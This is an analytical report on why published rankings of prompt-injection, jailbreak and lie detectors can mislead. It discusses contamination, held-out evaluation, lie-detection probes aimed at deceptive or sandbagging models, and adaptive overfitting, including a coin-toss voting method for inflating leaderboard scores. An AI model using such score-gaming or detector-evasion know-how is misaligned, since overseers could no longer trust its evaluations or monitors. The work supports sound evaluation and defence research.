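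Another of their checks can't detect contamination. They compared Gate AI's existing outputs with randomly shuffled labels and treat the resulting AUROC of 0.515 as evidence against leakage. But shuffling destroys any link between the outputs and the labels, so a detector that had memorised every test example would also score close to 0.5.

### Holding out whole datasets

A stricter method is to hold out whole datasets. The tester trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to activation probes for malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The three ways of testing gave these results for probes reading the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

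| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random split into five parts | 0.996 |
| Official test portions of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Whole datasets held out | 0.912 |

Given one harmless and one malicious prompt, the probe scored the harmless one higher 0.4% of the time with the random split and 8.8% of the time with whole datasets held out. Using the datasets' official test portions instead of the random split made no difference, because their examples come from the same sources as the training data. A leaderboard that uses a dataset's official test portion may therefore favour detectors trained on the rest of that dataset, even if no example appears in both portions. Across four language models, the gap between the random split and the test on held-out datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

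Part of the gap may arise because Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out tests, although a different probe scored each dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, pooling can misorder examples even when each probe orders its own dataset well. Accuracy on single datasets avoids some of this problem, but it also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets with official test portions.

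Fomin attributes much of the drop to surface cues. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the language model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time.

To find the cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin recalculated the weights with each dataset left out in turn, divided each new weight by the original, and recorded the lowest ratio for each feature. Suppose a feature for email formatting has a weight of −2.0 when the training data includes the harmless Enron emails and −0.1 when it doesn't. The ratio is 0.05, so the feature mainly identifies Enron emails. A lowest ratio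 close to 1 would mean the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts like the email formatting feature.

Datasets with a single label do not fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, such as balancing the classes and giving some examples more weight, but none closed it.

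Gate AI's result is more favourable. Constellation Network reports an F1 of 94.6% with each dataset held out, compared with 97.4% in the ordinary test. Flagging everything would give 84.4%, so Gate AI kept most of its advantage over that baseline. But two features of the test make it easier than it sounds:

- The engineers retrained only the classifier that makes the final decision. If the earlier stages had already learned from the held-out dataset, this test would not remove what they learned.
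- Three of the 16 datasets, with 3,000 of the 12,111 examples, come from one project, GenTel. When one of them is held out, the other two stay in the training data. Fomin avoided a similar problem by merging two datasets built on the same password game.

Gate AI did much worse than average on ILION-Bench, which Goehausen and Sousa attribute to the benchmark's role-playing format. This result is perhaps the best guide to how Gate AI would handle a kind of prompt that the other datasets lack.

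### Harmless prompts that contain trigger words

Detectors that rely on surface cues often flag harmless prompts. The researchers who developed the detector InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, published NotInject to measure this over-flagging. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how prompt-injection detectors behave on unfamiliar attacks, describes NotInject as a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The version in Gate AI's evaluation has 339 prompts, all harmless, so every flag is a false alarm.

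| Detector | False positive rate on NotInject | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Gate AI, according to the paper | 2.7% | 9 |
| Gate AI, according to the company's website | 2.06% | 7 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 42 |

The prompt counts are calculated from the rates. Llama Guard 3 does best, but it is designed to detect harmful content, not injections, so it is unlikely to react to the trigger words. Its F1 on ILION-Bench, which unlike NotInject contains attacks, is 0.011. A low rate on NotInject is therefore useful evidence only for a detector that also catches injections. Gate AI's rate probably makes it look better than it is, since it was trained on other NotInject prompts and could have learned to recognise their style.

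Lakera Guard's false alarms seem to have causes besides trigger words. In the results that Constellation Network collected, it flagged 17.4% of the harmless prompts from WildGuard, a higher rate than on NotInject, even though the WildGuard prompts weren't written to contain trigger words.

Behring tested how three detectors perform when trigger words and attacks don't occur together. The detectors were trained on four collections of direct injections, in which a user types an instruction to override the system's own. The first detector weighs the words in a prompt without using a language model. The second is ModernBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned by training a few added weights. The third is an activation probe on an unchanged ModernBERT.

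Behring's main metric was average precision. To calculate it, the tester lowers the threshold past each attack in turn, records the precision each time, and averages the results. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets about the base rate of attacks.

| Detector | Average precision, direct injections | Average precision, other families | AUROC, direct injections | AUROC, other families |
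|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.971 | 0.291 | 0.992 | 0.371 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.974 | 0.293 | 0.993 | 0.383 |
| Activation probe | 0.653 | 0.364 | 0.907 | 0.515 |
| Random scores | base rate | 0.374 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best AUROC on the unfamiliar material, 0.364, is below chance and came from the detector that did worst on direct injections. The two detectors that scored 0.97 on direct injections fell to 0.29, which means they tended to score harmless prompts higher than attacks. Both had learned phrases typical of direct injections. NotInject's harmless prompts contain such phrases, while the indirect injections in the test seldom use them.

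Behring deliberately chose difficult examples, and their mix explains much of the result. Of the 1,101 examples, 412 count as attacks, but only 112 are injections hidden in documents or tool results. The other 300 are harmful questions, which a prompt-injection detector, as Meta defines it, should let through. NotInject supplies 339 of the 689 harmless examples. The test is convincing evidence that the two detectors relied on wording, but it is a poor estimate of how they would perform on ordinary traffic, where few harmless messages resemble attacks.

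Another of Behring's tests separates the effect of a new dataset from that of a new type of attack. At a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned ModernBERT caught 93.4% of direct injections from familiar collections and 62.5% from a collection left out of training. The type of attack was the same and a search had found no near copies, so neither an unfamiliar attack type nor contamination explains the drop, which probably comes from differences in wording and style between the collections.

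### Lie detectors that point the wrong way

Some lie detectors also fall below chance on unfamiliar data. While competing in Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI assembled a battery of 28 datasets with 6,168 rows in total. The datasets cover factual lies, false claims of ignorance, secret-keeping, deliberate underperformance, hallucinations and dishonest reports by AI agents. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its activation probes on the battery without retraining them. Every probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one. An inversion is an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that lies tended to get lower lie scores than honest answers.

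An inverted probe with an AUROC of 0.30 still carries information, because reversing its scores would give 0.70, but a user would have to know in advance when to reverse them. EleutherAI interprets the probes as picking up real signals whose meaning depends on the situation. Its own contest probe may be one example. EleutherAI trained it by comparing models that obeyed an instruction to lie with models that disobeyed it, so the probe might partly measure obedience. If so, truthful answers would get the higher lie scores on a dataset where the instruction is to be honest.

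The number of datasets makes the finding somewhat weaker than it sounds. With 28 tests at the usual 5% level, a probe that gave random scores would show at least one significant inversion about half the time. All five probes would be unlikely to do so by chance alone, but a single inversion for one probe is not strong evidence.

The organisers' own detectors ranked very differently on the contest's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The task was to detect lies told by versions of the language model Qwen 3.5. Of the six baselines, an activation probe that used follow-up questions ranked first on Iris, with an AUROC of 0.989, and last on Notus, with 0.480. The baseline that used unrelated questions ranked last on Iris, with 0.445, and first on Notus, with 0.639. Each dataset had 400 rows. If about half were lies, random scores would usually give an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56, so most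 of the order on Notus is noise, but the probe's fall from 0.989 to chance is far too large to be noise.

EleutherAI also showed that a lie detector can succeed without any evidence in the reply. It took 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same claim not to know the answer. The claim was a lie only for the questions that Gemma could answer. Three language models acting as judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge itself could answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges apparently used their own ability to answer as a guide to Gemma's. This works when the two models have similar knowledge, but a score that depends on it might not carry over to a suspect model with much more knowledge than its judge, or to one whose developers have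 removed some of its knowledge.

### Last on one suite, first on another

GLiNER Guard Omni, also called Gliner-Guard-Omni, ranks last of 11 detectors in Wizwand's table for WildGuard prompts and first of the same 11 in its table for ToxicChat jailbreaking. Both tables come from one comparison in *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a paper that introduces a family of small, fast detectors. Stepanov and Smechov tested the 11 detectors on 12 sets of labels and reported macro F1. The next table shows six of the detectors, with ranks among all 11 in brackets.

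| Detector | WildGuard prompts | ToxicChat, safe or unsafe | ToxicChat, jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gliner-Guard-Omni | 0.726 (11) | 0.490 (11) | 0.705 (1) |
| Opir-multitask-large | 0.979 (1) | 0.573 (4) | 0.663 (2) |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 0.859 (10) | 0.632 (1) | 0.632 (3) |
| WildGuard | 0.904 (4) | 0.571 (5) | 0.571 (6) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.910 (3) | 0.570 (6) | 0.570 (7) |
| Opir-edge | 0.899 (6) | 0.509 (10) | 0.043 (11) |

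The two ToxicChat columns suggest that the reversal has more to do with the question each detector had to answer than with the prompts. Nemotron Safety Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each have the same score in both columns, and the scores of the two PolyGuard models in the comparison change by at most 0.0004 from one column to the other. This would be very unlikely if the correct labels differed between the columns. Most likely, the guard models gave one general verdict, and Stepanov and Smechov scored it twice against the same labels.

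For detectors such as Gliner-Guard-Omni and the Opir models, the tester supplies a list of possible labels with each text, so the same model can judge whether a prompt is unsafe or whether it is a jailbreak. Gliner-Guard-Omni rose from last place to first, apparently because the tester asked a different question. Its training would have helped, since Minko and colleagues included examples labelled for adversarial attacks. Opir-edge was trained only to choose between safe and unsafe, and its score fell sharply.

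The first place is also unusual for Gliner-Guard-Omni, which came last on five of the 12 sets of labels and no higher than fifth on the others. The jailbreaking table alone would therefore give a misleading impression of the detector, while the WildGuard table is fairly typical of its results.

Opir-multitask-large shows the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test. Its training data include part of WildGuard's training set, and it leads the best detector from outside the Opir family by seven points on WildGuard prompts, but it ranks tenth of 11 on OpenAI Moderation. Training on the official training set is legitimate, and it doesn't guarantee a high score, since the WildGuard model trained on the same collection and scored only 0.904. It isn't necessary for first place either, since Opir-multitask-large also leads on JBB-Behaviors, which Stepanov and Smechov do not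 list among their training sources.

### When scores and rankings carry over

In Stepanov and Smechov's results, a detector's rank on one label set is a weak guide to its rank on another. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. The correlations calculated from these results average 0.33 over all 66 pairs of label sets, and the one between WildGuard prompts and ToxicChat jailbreaking is −0.15.

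Rankings carry over better when the suites test for similar content. The correlation between OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat's toxicity labels, which both cover mainly offensive and harmful content, is 0.65. Most of the disagreement comes from Opir-multitask-large, which ranks tenth on OpenAI Moderation and second on ToxicChat's toxicity labels. The other ten detectors are in almost the same order on both. This pair stood out only after the calculation, so it illustrates the pattern but does not independently test it.

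The order of two detectors is also more stable when they share a design and training data and differ mainly in size. PolyGuard-Qwen scores higher than PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol, the smaller version, on 11 of the 12 sets of labels. The exception is JBB-Behaviors, where the smaller model leads by 0.0025. A public suite is therefore a more reliable guide for choosing between two sizes of the same detector than between products from different developers.

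Some results also hold up when a different team runs the test. Minko and colleagues compared WildGuard with GLiNER Guard Omni on prompts and responses from Aegis 2.0 and PolyGuard, and so did Stepanov and Smechov. The two teams used different versions of F1, so their scores can't be compared, but WildGuard scored higher than Omni in all eight comparisons. Omni's own developers, who had no reason to favour WildGuard, ran four of these. They also found that YuFeng-XGuard, a detector from another company, led on four of their five sets of examples, including both prompts and responses from PolyGuard, but its lead over an older Nemotron guard on Aegis 2.0 prompts was only 0.1 points.

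Scores can also carry over if the training data include something similar to the new dataset. The smallest drop in Fomin's per-dataset results, 1.2 points, was on "safeguard", a collection of synthetic prompt injections, and Gate AI lost only 2.8 points of F1 when each of its datasets was held out. In both studies, several other sources of injections stayed in the training data. Such results are somewhat reassuring for a team whose traffic resembles one of the public collections. A team with an unusual product, such as a role-play app or a tool for legal contracts, has much less reason to expect the published score.

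A ranking that holds across many fixed suites may not hold against attackers who study a detector and adapt to it. Goehausen and Sousa leave such attackers out of their evaluation. Fomin cites a study in which researchers got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks. He treats resistance to adaptive attacks as a separate question that needs its own tests.

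## Do repeated submissions inflate the scores?

Hiding the test prompts from entrants stops them from training on those prompts, but every published score still reveals something about the correct labels. Entrants can use that information in their next submission to raise a detector's score without improving the detector, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting.

Suppose a suite has 256 hidden prompts, and entrants submit a list with one label for each. An entrant scores 50.0% (128 correct), changes the first label and submits again. If the score rises to 50.4%, the new label is right, and if it falls to 49.6%, the old one was. By changing one label at a time, the entrant can learn all 256 labels in 257 submissions. The entrant can then submit a perfect list without having learned anything about how to recognise an unsafe prompt.

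### A detector made of coin tosses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs fewer submissions. A slightly stronger version works like this on a suite with 128 safe and 128 unsafe prompts:

1. The entrant submits 100 lists of labels, each made by tossing a coin for every prompt. The scores average 50%, but a typical list lands about 2.5 points above or below that by luck.
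2. The entrant inverts every list that scored below 50%, so that a score of 47% becomes 53%. The lists now average 52.5%.
3. For each prompt, the entrant takes the label that most of the 100 lists give it, and submits the result.

Each list now has a 52.5% chance of being right on any one prompt, so the number of correct votes averages 52.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only if the count falls at least half a standard deviation below average, so it is right on about 69% of the prompts. For k lists and n prompts, the expected score is Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

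The table would show 69%, but the true accuracy would still be 50%. Many detector tables require entrants to submit a program instead of a list, but this doesn't prevent the attack. A program can hash each prompt's text and use the result to assign an arbitrary but repeatable label. One hundred such programs can vote on any new prompt, and the vote will be right half the time.

The usual 95% interval for a score of 69% on 256 prompts is 63% to 74%, which excludes the true value. Its formula assumes that nobody used the test results to build the detector. Keeping only the highest-scoring of the 100 lists would have given about 58%, so most of the inflation comes from combining them.

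Blum and Hardt discard the lists below 50% instead of inverting them, which would give about 64% here. They tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The combined list scored well above chance on those 4,000 but at chance on the other 8,000.

### Fixed and adaptive submissions

If an entrant chooses all k detectors before seeing any score, the number of submissions has little effect on the error. The probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test examples. So with at least 95% probability, all k scores are within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of their true values, a limit that grows very slowly with k. If the entrant can use earlier scores to choose later detectors, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

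The next table compares that limit with the inflation from the coin-toss vote, in percentage points.

| Lists scored | Limit if fixed in advance, 256 prompts | Coin-toss vote, 256 prompts | Limit if fixed in advance, 10,000 prompts | Coin-toss vote, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 | 19 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 44 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 50 | 2.5 | 29 |

A thousand lists of coin tosses are enough to produce a score of 94% on the small suite, but only 60% on the large one.

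### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a way to publish scores that leaks much less. They noticed that a leaderboard only has to report the best result so far, not the score of every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a step size, say two points, and publishes the first score rounded to the nearest step. A score of 81.6% appears as 82%.
2. The operator scores each later submission privately and compares it with the published best.
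3. If the new score isn't more than one step higher, the operator repeats the old figure. An entrant whose second submission scores 83.1% sees 82% again, and would also have seen 82% after scoring 60%.
4. If the new score is more than one step higher, the operator publishes it, again rounded. A third submission at 84.7% appears as 84%.

An attacker who submits random lists now learns something only when one of them sets a record, and each record makes the next one less likely. Among 100 random lists, about five would set a record even without the step, so the attacker has about five useful lists to combine instead of 100.

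A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step. The operator compares the new submission, prompt by prompt, with the previous best and publishes the score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. This is a low threshold. If the invented detector A had been submitted after B, its gain of 2.3 points would have just exceeded the standard error of 2.0, although McNemar's test gave p = 0.33 for that pair. A new record on a Ladder table is therefore weak evidence that the new detector is better.

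To see how the restriction affects honest entrants, Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version on AI agents that develop models, telling them only whether each model had beaten the previous best. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

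The Ladder's formal guarantee is of little use for a small suite. With 256 prompts and 100 submissions, no step size brings the guaranteed error below 50 points. The one-bit version has a tighter guarantee. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 submissions, Bertran and colleagues can guarantee the first record to within 2.4 points and the seventh to within 4.7. With 256 examples, these figures would be about 11 and 21. Entrants can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts, since the number of examples needed grows with the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

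Tables with many columns leak more information about the test data. A new detector may have the best score for some mixture of jailbreaks, toxicity and false alarms without being best overall, which means that many more submissions set some kind of record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) tested this on four benchmarks for language models. An attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the rules by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten all of them.

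The combined rule took first place on the reused questions in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task scores, but it never came first on the held-out questions. The attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three, far more than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### Kaggle and ImageNet

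Researchers who looked for adaptive overfitting have found little of it. Kaggle provides a good test because it randomly splits each hidden test set into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Even in a competition with 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores agreed closely.

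In most of the 34 competitions ranked by accuracy, the average gap was under two points, and it favoured the private part about as often as the public one. Five had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data at random, another had data from only seven people, and the other three had test sets of 90, 100 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because in some of them the gap was smaller among the very best submissions. But they suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against it.

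ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had tested models for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but these drops alone do not show that reuse of the original test sets had inflated the scores.

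The pattern across models points to another cause. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models would have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old images came with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The order of the models also barely changed. The ImageNet leader fell only to third, with 72.2%, the same rounded score as the new leader. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by selecting the easiest candidate images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that these results surprised many in the field, including its own authors.

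In one popular explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements in effect apply the Ladder's rule themselves. In another, Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are simple to describe, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a test set. They compressed each agent's method into a 32-token prompt and gave it to a fresh agent that had never received a validation score, which largely matched the original's performance.

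The same experiment did produce inflated scores when Bertran and colleagues gave some agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short description.

### Small suites with few entrants

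The reassuring evidence comes mostly from test sets much larger than the 165 prompts in Raucle's table. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern when developers design their models before any of them uses the test set, because machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand examples.

Ordinary tuning can matter at that scale, even without an attack, because the winner's curse also applies to versions of a single detector. If a developer tries 50 equally accurate versions, any two of which disagree on 10% of prompts, and keeps the one that scores best, its score will be about 3.1 points too high on 256 prompts and about 0.5 points too high on 10,000. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls tuning a model's settings on the test set common practice, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same selection effect when developers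 search for better prompts.

Many detector leaderboards also lack the private test examples that Kaggle uses for its final ranking. A Kaggle entrant who fits a model to the public examples gains nothing in that ranking and may lose places. Raucle and GuardBench use public prompts, so a developer can privately test any number of versions and submit one without anyone else knowing how many they tried.

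Having few entrants could make a leaderboard's rankings more or less reliable. Fewer teams make fewer submissions, which limits how much information about the test leaks. But on Kaggle and ImageNet, everyone developed against the same test, so any inflation probably affected all entrants and left the ranking intact. If an operator tunes its own product on a test suite that rivals have never used, only that product's score is inflated, which could change the ranking. Nothing published shows that Raucle or any other operator did this, but the ImageNet evidence does not rule it out.

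### Private variants

The best-documented case of selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Including Chatbot Arena's separate table for image tasks, Meta tested 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

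They also measured what a company could gain from repeated submissions. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The intervals around the two scores overlap widely, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits every time. With intervals of that width, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

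The second gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality. A company that chooses among different versions often gets a better model as well as a luckier score, and only the part of the gain due to luck is inflation. The size of the effect in simulations is also unclear, because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena and made the models in both trials. They disclose this, and anyone with access to the platform could repeat the test with identical copies.

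Developers who test variants privately also collect users' prompts from each one. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena with one variant and 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A detector's developer could gain in the same way from a test suite whose operator releases some of the prompts.

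### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection contest of July 2026, is a rare safety leaderboard with hidden data, frequent submissions and a detailed account from an entrant. Cadenza Labs organised it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large models for researchers. Nine independent teams made the datasets, and Cadenza Labs told them to keep the data private until the contest ended. According to EleutherAI, 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The public scores came from Iris and Notus, while separate test data would decide the final placings.

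Teams could submit every 30 minutes during the main phase, so one team could make 1,488 submissions in 31 days. The published balanced accuracies all fit multiples of 1/400, which suggests that each of the six combinations of dataset and model had 400 rows, half of them lies. With that many submissions and rows, the coin-toss vote could reach a balanced accuracy of about 74% using only the overall score as feedback. It could reach 94% if teams saw a separate score for each combination and their programs could tell the combinations apart. There is no sign that any team tried this.

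The contest went as follows, in EleutherAI's account. The weekly figures do not always come from the same track.

| Period | Ranking metric | EleutherAI | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | balanced accuracy | 0.71 | yy, 0.90 |
| Week 2 | balanced accuracy | 0.87 | SAIN, 0.83 |
| Week 3 | balanced accuracy | 0.890 | SAIN, 0.833 |
| Week 4 | AUROC | 0.945 | SAIN, about 0.90 |
| Last day, white-box | AUROC | 0.945 | SAIN, about 0.97 |
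| Last day, black-box | AUROC | 0.926 | SAIN, about 0.95 |

The early leader, yy, had used a stronger trusted model than the rules allowed and was later disqualified. But because its black-box method appeared to have beaten every white-box entry, EleutherAI concentrated on black-box methods from then on. A leaderboard can thus influence other teams' research even when its top score is invalid.

EleutherAI made 26 submissions in reaching 0.87. Most tested a specific hypothesis rather than aiming for a record. The team also used coding agents heavily, and two researchers produced about 290 versions of their detector in a month. Such automation lets a small team make as many adaptive choices as a much larger group once could.

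After the third week, the organisers changed the ranking metric from balanced accuracy to AUROC. Cadenza Labs had announced before the contest began that the final ranking would use average AUROC, so the change brought the public table into line with it. The change also makes scores hard to compare over time. EleutherAI's final white-box detector scores 0.890 on balanced accuracy and 0.945 on AUROC, so the new metric alone could account for the team's apparent improvement from 0.890 to 0.945 between the third and fourth weeks. Two of the organisers' baseline probes swapped places under the new metric.

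Iris, one of the two datasets, did little to separate the leading teams. The organisers' simplest strong baseline, a language model asked to judge the transcript, had an average AUROC of 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus. Even a perfect score on Iris would have raised that baseline's overall average by only 0.02. From the second week to the end, EleutherAI's average rose from 0.985 to 0.987 on Iris and from 0.871 to 0.903 on Notus. The top rankings therefore depended mostly on Notus, which contains half of the rows.

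EleutherAI led the white-box table for about 30 of the 31 days, not counting the disqualified entry. On the last day, SAIN made a rapid series of small improvements and took first place on both tables. Its method used a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting, and took about 15 minutes to run.

SAIN's lead of about 0.025 is unlikely to be due only to the luck of many attempts. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 for EleutherAI's white-box average, if all the rows are independent. A team that submitted 48 equally good detectors in a day would have a best score about 0.01 too high, or less if the detectors made similar mistakes. However, SAIN could also have adjusted its prompts to the particular kinds of lie in Iris and Notus, which this calculation can't rule out. EleutherAI had the same incentive, and the prizes for each week's public scores strengthened it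 for every team.

### What the private results can show

When EleutherAI published its account, the organisers had not yet announced the rankings on the private test data. Comparing those with the public rankings would show whether SAIN keeps its lead. If most teams keep their order, as they did on Kaggle, the public rankings were a good guide to relative quality despite the repeated submissions.

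A fall in the scores themselves would be harder to interpret, because the private data may contain new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues report on Anthropic's alignment research blog that fine-tuned lie detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie. New kinds of lie, or a shift from prompted to trained models, could lower every team's score even if each had submitted only once.

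The organisers could distinguish real progress from fitting to the public rows by running old submissions as well as final ones on the private data. EleutherAI's average AUROC rose by 0.017 between the second week and the end. If its final detector also beats its earlier one on the private data, the later work brought real progress. If the gain disappears, the team may have fitted its detector to the public rows, though the improvement could also be real but limited to lies like those in Notus. New rows from the makers of Iris and Notus would settle that question, since they would contain the same kinds of lie but would not have been used for the public scores. Outsiders could run part of this test once the data are public. For example, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* preserves the team's exact detector, with its threshold and a hash of the file.

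## What standards would make the comparisons trustworthy?

Most published results lack details that an outsider would need to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models on 635 tests. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The audit draws on shared databases, so some of the missing details may exist in the original papers. It covers AI models in general, but detector tables have similar gaps. A maintainer can close most of these gaps with a fixed record for each row and a few rules for the whole table.

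### A minimum record for one row

The usual entry for the invented detector, tested on 128 unsafe and 128 safe prompts, would look like this.

| Rank | Detector | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ExampleGuard | 0.924 |

A minimum record of the same test, also invented, has nine fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model | example-org/exampleguard-2-8b, commit 7c1e9a4; hash of the model file begins 3fa9; bf16 precision |
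| Test set | Example Suite 1.3.0, commit b20d5f1; 128 unsafe and 128 safe prompts, all in English |
| Label mapping | "harmful" and "jailbreak" count as unsafe; "harmless" and "borderline" count as safe |
| Threshold rule | flag if the score is above 0.5, the developer's default; no adjustment on these prompts |
| Adapter | version 1.2.0, with the developer's own template; unreadable outputs count as errors (none occurred) |
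| Detection rate | 115 of 128, or 89.8% (95% interval 83.4–94.0%) |
| False positive rate | 6 of 128, or 4.7% (95% interval 2.2–9.8%) |
| Known contamination | near copies of 9 unsafe prompts in the published training data; detection rate without them 106 of 119, or 89.1%; part of the training data unpublished |
| Who ran it and who paid | the table's maintainer, 2 October 2026; the developer supplied $50 of computing credit |

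If one message in 1,000 is unsafe, the two error rates imply that only about 2% of this detector's flags would be correct. Given the interval for the false positive rate, that share could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

Most of the fields take a few minutes to fill in, because the tester already knows the answers. Contamination is the exception, since the tester can search only the training data that the developer has published. "None found" and "not checked" should be separate entries, because readers may mistake a blank for a clean result. For a hosted detector, the tester has to give a version name and the test date instead of the hashes.

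The last field helps readers decide which choices to examine, though it doesn't determine whether a result is right. It should include the sponsor's name and what the sponsor contributed. Artificial Analysis did not state what NVIDIA contributed.

### When are two scores comparable?

With records like this, software can decide which scores belong in the same ranking. Mozilla.ai has built such a check into any-guardrail, its software library for running detectors. According to its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, every score carries a "comparison cohort" made up of the dataset, its revision, the label mapping, the metric, the threshold policy and the harness. The software puts two scores in the same column only if all of these match. This separates F1 scores at each detector's best threshold from F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5, and results on one release of ToxicChat from results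 on another. Missing scores appear as dashes, not zeros. If Wizwand had used such a rule and treated prompts and responses as different label mappings, its two scores for Llama Guard 3 would not have been in one ranking.

Mozilla.ai's worked example is a detector from deepset with an F1 of 0.91 on deepset's own collection of prompt injections. The record marks the score as contaminated because deepset trained the detector on that collection. But the contamination mark is not part of the cohort, so a contaminated score can still appear in the same column as clean ones.

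The check compares descriptions of tests, so it can match scores from tests that differed. In the deepset example, the entry for the harness is "published:model-card", which means the score comes from the developer's own page. Two developers with different test code could both have that entry. Two dataset revisions marked "unspecified", as on Mozilla.ai's page on PIGuard, would also match. A safer rule would treat an unknown value as different from every other value, including another unknown one. Many scores copied from publications would then have no other score beside them, which would fairly reflect how little they can be compared.

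### Publishing the result on every prompt

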